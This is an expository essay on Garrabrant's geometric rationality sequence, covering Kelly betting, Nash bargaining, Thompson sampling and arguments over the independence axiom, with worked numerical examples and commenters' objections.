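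Let the favoured outcome have probability p and net odds b, and let the other have probability q = 1 − p and net odds 1/b, so that the two prices add to one. The two selves initially plan to bet fractions p and q of the money. If the second self bet and won, it would make a profit of q/b. The first self can persuade it not to bet by reducing its own stake by q/b, which leaves the second self as well off as if it had bet and its outcome had occurred. The remaining stake is p − q/b, the Kelly fraction.

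But bookmakers usually take a cut. Suppose that a winning bet on either side pays only 95 cents of profit per dollar. Each claim now costs about 51.3 cents, so buying a guaranteed dollar as two claims costs almost $1.03. If the selves still bet separately, heads-self turns $60 into $117 after heads, and tails-self turns $40 into $78 after tails. They would do better in both cases by cancelling the $40 that each bets against the other. The bettor would then put $20 on heads and keep the other $80, ending with $119 after heads and $80 after tails.

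Any stake on heads between $17.89 and $22 leaves neither self worse off than separate betting would, so ownership alone doesn't determine which stake in that range is fair. At $22, heads-self has $120.90 and tails-self still has $78, so heads-self takes the whole gain. The 2025 post's rule of compensation would lead to this stake if applied here. At $17.89, heads-self still has $117 and tails-self has $82.11.

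Garrabrant's answer is to have the selves bargain. In Nash bargaining, each party has a zero point, the outcome from which its gains are counted, and the parties choose the option that maximises the product of their gains. If some parties should count for more than others, each gain is raised to the power of that party's weight. Garrabrant sets both zero points at having no money and uses the probabilities as weights, so for a stake of x dollars on heads the selves maximise

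(100 + 0.95x)^0.6 × (100 − x)^0.4.

This is the geometric expectation of the bettor's wealth, so the bargain must produce the Kelly stake. The Kelly formula gives 0.6 − 0.4/0.95, or about 0.179, which is a stake of $17.89. Tails-self gets the whole gain.

That follows from what each self can buy, though it looks lopsided. Heads-self pays 51.3 cents for each dollar it will have after heads, whether it buys from the bookmaker or from tails-self. Tails-self can buy more cheaply than from the bookmaker by holding a dollar in cash, which it keeps however the coin lands, and selling heads-self the right to that dollar after heads for 51.3 cents. The right to the dollar after tails then costs tails-self only 48.7 cents, and $40 buys $82.11 at that price. The two internal prices add up to one dollar, so the ownership argument again works exactly.

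Nash bargaining doesn't require a common scale for the parties' gains. If tails-self counted its money in yen, every option's product would change by the same factor, so the same option would still have the highest product. This helps when the parties are different people, whose utilities are hard to compare.

But the zero points do matter. With the original coin at even odds, the two selves would agree to stake $10 if they counted their gains from $50 instead of from nothing. If they counted from the $100 each would have without a bet, they wouldn't bet at all, because any stake takes money from one of them. In the 95-cent case, counting from the $117 and $78 they could get by betting separately gives a stake of about $20.36, and both selves gain. Garrabrant chooses no money as the zero point without defending the choice, yet the Kelly stake depends on it.

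### Do possible selves have a claim?

Garrabrant's bettor makes the same bets as someone with logarithmic utility, but for a different reason. Each of the bettor's possible selves values every dollar equally, and the caution comes from multiplying their gains instead of adding them. This argument applies even if the bettor bets only once.

Garrabrant's argument assumes that the bettor's self in each outcome has a claim on the money, which a bettor who values every dollar equally can deny. Taking $40 from another person certainly makes somebody poorer, but staking tails-self's $40 on heads does so only if the coin lands tails, and the bettor has already allowed for that by giving tails a 40 percent chance. Garrabrant replies that a bettor who keeps maximising expected wealth accumulates money in a less and less likely world and can't send any of it to the other worlds. That is true, but the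 all-in bettor already knew it and thought the gamble worthwhile. The reply will persuade only those who already think that each outcome deserves some consideration of its own.

The match between Marge's bets and her friends' combined bets gives some support for Kelly betting that doesn't rely on fairness. Other cautious bettors' bets don't match in this way. If all three had square-root utility, which belongs to Samuelson's family of functions, Garrabrant and Kelly would together bet about $59 on tails on the first toss, and Marge would bet about $110. If all three bet half Kelly, they would match on the first toss but not on the second, when Garrabrant and Kelly would have a net $13 on tails and Marge almost $5 on heads. So a group has a good reason to bet Kelly if it wants its bets to be the same however its members pool their money, and wants its trust in each member to change according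 to Bayes' rule. It is less clear why one person with one coin should care about meeting these conditions.

For Demski, a person whose utility is logarithmic in money should bet Kelly, but Garrabrant's reasoning implies that this person should bet less. When the person's possible selves bargain, they maximise the expected logarithm of utility, which is already a logarithm of money. If utility is the logarithm of one dollar plus wealth, they stake about $17 on the 60 percent coin instead of $20.

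Garrabrant hesitates to go this far. Betting on the double logarithm loses the match between Marge and her friends, and the long-run argument also counts against it. Garrabrant is also unsure how people could tell whether they value money logarithmically or only think so because Kelly betting feels natural to them.

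## Should agents maximise a geometric average and give up the independence axiom?

The techniques that Garrabrant groups with Kelly betting all geometrically maximise something, though not the same thing.

| Technique | What it maximises | What the average runs over |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly betting | Wealth | Possible outcomes |
| Nash bargaining | Each person's expected utility, counted from a zero point | The people bargaining |
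| Bayesian updating | The probability given to the true state of the world | Possible states, weighted by the old beliefs |
| Thompson sampling | The probability of choosing the best action | Hypotheses about the world |

Bayesian updating is the hardest part to express as maximising a geometric average. Suppose someone gives three possibilities probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and has to choose new probabilities x, y and z. With no new evidence, the geometric average x^0.5 × y^0.3 × z^0.2 is largest if they keep the old ones. If they learn that the third possibility is false, z has to be zero, so the average is zero whatever x and y are. Garrabrant avoids this by requiring only that x + y be at least some number just below one, then letting that number approach one. In the limit, x is 0.625 and y is 0.375, which keeps their ratio at 5 to 3, as Bayes' rule requires. Someone who maximised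 the ordinary average instead would become certain of the first possibility.

### Thompson sampling

Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the hypotheses on which left is better have a total probability of 70 percent. If the agent goes left with probability x, its chance of choosing the best action is x on those hypotheses and 1 − x on the others. The geometric expectation of this chance is x^0.7 × (1 − x)^0.3. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives 0.7/x = 0.3/(1 − x), so the maximum is at x = 0.7. With any number of actions, the same calculation leads the agent to choose each one with the probability that it is best. An agent that maximised the ordinary average, 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x), would go left every time.

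Going right 30 percent of the time lets the agent learn, even though it looks wasteful. In *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, Garrabrant imagines a hypothesis that is accurate except for one false prediction, that wolves will eat the agent if it takes a certain harmless action. An agent that gives this hypothesis enough weight and maximises expected reward never tries the action, so it never finds out that there are no wolves. A Thompson sampler occasionally tries it, and the false hypothesis loses probability each time. As long as the true hypothesis starts with some probability, the chance that the sampler acts correctly approaches one.

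### Where ordinary averages remain

Garrabrant keeps the ordinary average in some places. Under a single hypothesis, going left may be rewarded only half the time, and the agent uses the ordinary expected reward to decide which action is best under that hypothesis. Nash bargaining likewise uses ordinary expected utility to value each person's prospects, and multiplies only the expected utilities of different people.

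The multiplication is meant to protect minorities. If any hypothesis or person gets zero, the product is zero, so the agent can't ignore one of them to get a larger total. Garrabrant thinks there may be nobody to protect inside a single hypothesis or person, so the parts "are allowed to exploit each other". If these units are too large, one extravagant claim or one person with enormous utilities can dominate everything, while units that are too small make the agent spread its choices over every option in proportion to its value, without ever really maximising anything.

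Garrabrant says that where to draw the boundary depends on context, and he has no general rule for it. In one reader's example, the boundary determines whether an agent guesses or passes. A suitcase has a six-digit lock, and a correct guess is worth 10, a wrong guess 1 and passing 9. A Thompson sampler that treats each of the million combinations as a separate hypothesis never passes, because on every hypothesis some guess beats passing. If it treats the combination as chance within one hypothesis, guessing has an expected value of slightly more than 1, so it passes. The reader noted that geometric averaging doesn't cause this failure, since a simple vote among the hypotheses fails in the same way.

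The units can also be parts of one person. *Respecting your Local Preferences* describes someone who is two-thirds devoted to saving the world and one-third to playing video games. Majority rule would give all of this person's time to saving the world. Nash bargaining would give saving the world two-thirds of the time, if each part values every hour it gets equally and measures its gains from a baseline of zero hours.

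It also matters which quantity the agent maximises. Garrabrant considers a donor who wants to geometrically maximise the money available to effective altruism. If the movement already has $1 billion, a gain or loss of $10,000 changes the logarithm of the total almost exactly in proportion, so the donor should gamble as if every dollar counted equally. But Garrabrant argues that the movement's members make highly correlated decisions, so when thousands of them take the same gamble, the whole $1 billion may be at risk.

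### Giving up an axiom

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms behaves as if maximising the expectation of a single utility function. Such an agent is called VNM rational. The axioms concern lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Under the independence axiom, lottery A is at least as good as lottery B exactly when a mixture of A and a third lottery C is at least as good as the same mixture of B and C. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer an 80 percent chance of water and a 20 percent chance of tea to an 80 percent chance of water and a 20 percent chance of coffee.

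Garrabrant calls an agent geometrically rational if there is a set of utility functions U, with a probability distribution P over them, such that the agent ranks every lottery L by

G over U drawn from P of (E over outcomes O drawn from L of U(O)).

The agent works out the lottery's ordinary expected utility under each utility function, then takes the geometric expectation of the results. If P gives all its weight to one function, the geometric expectation is just that function's expected utility, so the agent is VNM rational. Garrabrant offers this definition only for the argument about the axioms and doesn't think it is good enough in general.

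Kelly betting by itself doesn't violate independence because, as Garrabrant says in a comment, it amounts to maximising one utility function, the logarithm of wealth. At most it violates a different axiom, continuity, because a Kelly bettor won't accept any chance of ending with nothing, however large the prize. An agent violates independence only when it bargains between several utility functions.

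Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory (discussed below), had earlier found a case of this kind. One AI wants at least 60 percent of the universe made into paperclips, and another wants at least 60 percent made into staples. They consider merging to avoid a war. Suppose the merged AI would succeed 90 percent of the time if it tried for paperclips and 89 percent of the time if it tried for staples. If it maximised the sum of the two utilities, it would always choose paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge. Both might agree to a coin flip, which would give the paperclip AI a 45 percent chance of getting what it wants and the staple AI a 44.5 percent chance. But a VNM rational agent never strictly prefers a coin flip to both of its possible results, because the flip's expected utility lies between theirs.

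One commenter suggested flipping the coin first and then building an AI with whichever goal wins. The new AI would be VNM rational, but the two original AIs, as a group, would still have preferred the flip to either result.

### Atlanta, Boston or California

Garrabrant's main example is a married couple. Alice wants to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if those were the only options they would move to Boston. But Bob has an 80 percent chance of a job offer in California, which he would like far more than either city. If the offer comes, they will move there, but they have to decide where to move if it doesn't.

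Garrabrant gives no numbers, but the following utilities fit the story. Alice and Bob have equal weight, and both their utilities are measured from zero. The geometric expectation is then the square root of the product of their utilities, so the options can be ranked by the product.

| Option | Alice | Bob | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Boston | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
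| California | 1 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 1.2 | 8.2 | 9.84 | 9.4 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 1 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 9.6 |

Between the two cities alone, Boston wins by 3 to 2. With California possible, Atlanta becomes the better fallback, by 9.84 to 8.6, because Bob's prospects are now so good that a small loss to him matters less than a gain for Alice. Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed the couple's preference, which violates independence. With these utilities, any chance above one in nine reverses it. A couple that added their utilities would choose Boston both times.

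One commenter found this idea of fairness odd. If the offer doesn't come, Bob has lost California and has to live in the city he likes least. It might be fairer to favour whoever has had worse luck. The couple could do this by multiplying their utilities in each outcome and taking the ordinary average of the products. Atlanta would then score 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 and Boston 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6. This rule chooses Boston both times and satisfies independence. So caring about fairness requires giving up the axiom only if the couple cares about fairness in people's chances as well as in what they end up with.

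### Can a bookmaker exploit them?

The traditional argument for the axiom is that anyone who violates it can lose money for nothing. Suppose a bookmaker lets the couple choose a fallback and they choose Atlanta. The offer doesn't come, and the bookmaker lets them switch to Boston for a penny. If they still prefer Boston to Atlanta, they will pay for something they could have had for free.

Garrabrant replies that they would turn the bookmaker down because they are updateless, meaning that they follow the policy that was best before the news arrived. Under that policy, Bob's good prospects in California still count. Even if they had never discussed a fallback, they could ask which one they would have chosen and follow it.

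*On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, makes the reply more precise using a result that Peter Hammond published in 1988. Hammond showed that dynamic consistency and consequentialism together imply independence. Dynamic consistency means carrying out the plan one made. Consequentialism here means that each choice depends only on what can still happen. A bookmaker can't exploit someone who always carries out their plan, so an agent can avoid exploitation by keeping dynamic consistency and dropping consequentialism. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice.

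Elliott Thornley replied in the comments with an argument from Johan Gustafsson. When resolute people carry out their plan, they may still have their original preferences, in which case they act against them. Otherwise their preferences have changed, and their resolution hasn't shown that the original ones were rational. The post's author answered that the preferences were about the whole plan from the start and never change. For Alice and Bob, this means they prefer Boston to Atlanta only if the chance of California was below one in nine. That is consistent, and the bookmaker gets nothing, but nobody can say which city they prefer without knowing which chances they once had.

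Garrabrant goes further, arguing that every known case for utility functions assumes that people stop caring about possible worlds once they learn they aren't in them. A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging shows why someone might want to keep caring about them. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor pays a player $10,000, but only if the player would have handed over $100 on tails. Being someone who pays is worth $4,950 on average before the toss, but once the coin has landed tails, paying just loses $100.

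This is a good reason to keep to a policy, but not in itself a reason to violate independence. According to *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, updateless decision theory always maximises expected utility as judged in advance. The player who pays $100 can value every dollar equally and be VNM rational. Updatelessness protects Alice and Bob from the bookmaker, but they prefer Atlanta as a fallback only because they multiply their utilities.

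The same protection is needed when a geometric rule is applied afresh at each step, because the rule can then recommend a series of choices that lowers everyone's expectations. One reader pointed to an argument that a related view, which gives priority to people with poor prospects, has this problem. Suppose two people toss a coin. After the toss, they can either take 4 each or give 12 to the winner and 1 to the loser. The rule then picks the equal split, because 4 × 4 is larger than 12 × 1. But if they agree before the toss to refuse the equal split, each can expect 6.5 instead of 4. Applying the rule to policies before the toss selects this agreement, since 6.5 × 6.5 is larger than 4 × 4. They must then keep to it after the toss, when one of them is about to get 1.

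### Harsanyi's theorem and compensation

A commenter called Closed Limelike Curves objected that Garrabrant's rule doesn't describe preferences. In the 1950s, John Harsanyi proved that a group must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group and all its members are VNM rational and the group respects any preference its members all share. On this view, Nash bargaining may be a sensible way for a couple to settle disputes, but it is a mistake to call it a form of rationality and use it as evidence against the axioms.

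Harsanyi's theorem can't settle whether to give up independence, because it assumes that the group satisfies it. A later LessWrong post on geometric utilitarianism suggests reading the theorem as an impossibility result. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $100 and each values every dollar equally. Maximising a weighted sum of their utilities never favours a compromise, because it gives everything to one of them unless the weights balance exactly, in which case all divisions score the same. The product of their utilities, with equal weights, is largest when each gets $50. Its author also proved that any outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing maximises some weighted geometric average, but if the weights are derived from the outcome, they can't help anyone choose it.

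Compensation is a more serious problem for Garrabrant's example. If the offer doesn't come, Alice loses 1 unit of utility and Bob gains 2 when they move to Boston instead of Atlanta. If Bob could transfer 1.5 to Alice, both would be better off by 0.5. A commenter made this point by suggesting an insurance contract. Garrabrant agreed that if the couple could transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum and compensate whoever loses. He deliberately chose a major decision for the example, because Bob might have no good way to compensate Alice for it.

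*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* shows how much this assumption matters. Alice and Bob are dividing 100 tokens, each worth one cent to her and $10 million to him. Without payments, Nash bargaining gives them 50 tokens each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. If Bob can pay her, he takes every token and they split the resulting $1 billion equally. One reader doubted that Alice deserves half, but the bargain wastes nothing. When both people value money linearly and have enough of it, they choose whatever produces the largest total and bargain only over how to divide it. Alice and Bob's change of mind about Boston therefore depends on it being difficult for them to compensate each other.

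### Including the missed offer in the outcome

Another way to keep the axiom is to describe the outcomes more fully. One commenter suggested a single utility function for the couple that accounts for whether the offer came. "Atlanta after a missed offer" would then be a different outcome from "Atlanta", and the couple could rank them differently without violating the axiom.

The suggestion doesn't quite work as stated, because the description would also have to include how likely the offer had been. The couple's best fallback is Boston when the chance of California is 5 percent and Atlanta when it is 80 percent, even though the offer fails to come in both cases.

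*On The Independence Axiom* objects to the whole approach because, with enough detail in the outcomes, no behaviour could violate independence, and the axiom could no longer be used to show that anyone was wrong. Its main example is the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain €1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of €1 million, a 10 percent chance of €5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10 percent chance of €5 million to an 11 percent chance of €1 million. Replacing an 89 percent chance of €1 million with nothing in both options of the first pair gives the second pair, so independence forbids this combination of preferences. Thornley thinks the combination can be rational, because getting nothing after turning down a certain million is more disappointing and so is a different outcome. That seems right for disappointment, which is a real experience.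 It is harder to accept for Alice and Bob, who may be including the lost chance in the outcome only because their rule of fairness needs it.

### Zero points and groups of groups

The couple's choices also depend on where they set the zero of their utilities. If Alice measures hers from 0.8 instead of zero, Atlanta scores higher than Boston, 1.2 to 0.6, with no job in prospect. Atlanta is still the better fallback when California is possible, so the reversal disappears. Utility has no natural zero, unlike money and the probabilities in Thompson sampling, which Garrabrant describes as "semi-principled".

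In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski proposed a zero point for an AI that thinks people are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies. Making rainbows everywhere is worth 200 if people value rainbows, and making puppies everywhere is worth 180 if they value puppies. An updateless AI that maximises expected utility always makes rainbows, for an average of 100, even after learning that people want puppies. Demski would instead have the two hypotheses bargain, with each one's zero point set at what it would get on average if the AI simply acted on what it learned. The puppy hypothesis's zero point is 90, so it can't end up with nothing.

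This works poorly when two hypotheses are exact opposites. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so the product of the gains is zero for every acceptable policy, even if some of those policies are better for other hypotheses. Demski notes that the proposal is VNM rational, unlike Garrabrant's, so it doesn't support giving up independence.

The same difficulty spoils one of the attractions of Kelly betting, that a group's bets don't depend on how its members pool their money. The 2025 LessWrong post that explains Garrabrant's sequence shows that bargaining between two groups can give a different result from bargaining among all their members. Suppose each group's score is the product of its members' gains, and that without a deal the first group would score 3 and the second 1. One option gives them scores of 4 and 10, and another gives them 6 and 5. If all the members bargained together,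 they would choose the first option, because 4 × 10 = 40 is more than 6 × 5 = 30. If they bargained as two groups, they would multiply the groups' improvements over having no deal and choose the second option, because (6 − 3) × (5 − 1) = 12 is more than (4 − 3) × (10 − 1) = 9. The results are guaranteed to match if both groups would score zero without a deal, as they would if everyone measured their gains from having no money.

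Garrabrant had meant to work out a theoretical foundation before publishing, but never did. *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*, the last post in the sequence, admits "I don't have the math". It lists the origin of the zero points among the flaws that earlier posts had played down, and says that most of the sequence amounted to "Maybe instead of adding, you should multiply". Garrabrant also suspects that evolution inclined people towards geometric rationality, but had not looked deeply at the evidence. Despite attacking expected utility, Garrabrant sees nothing wrong with having a utility function, and claims only that rationality doesn't require one.
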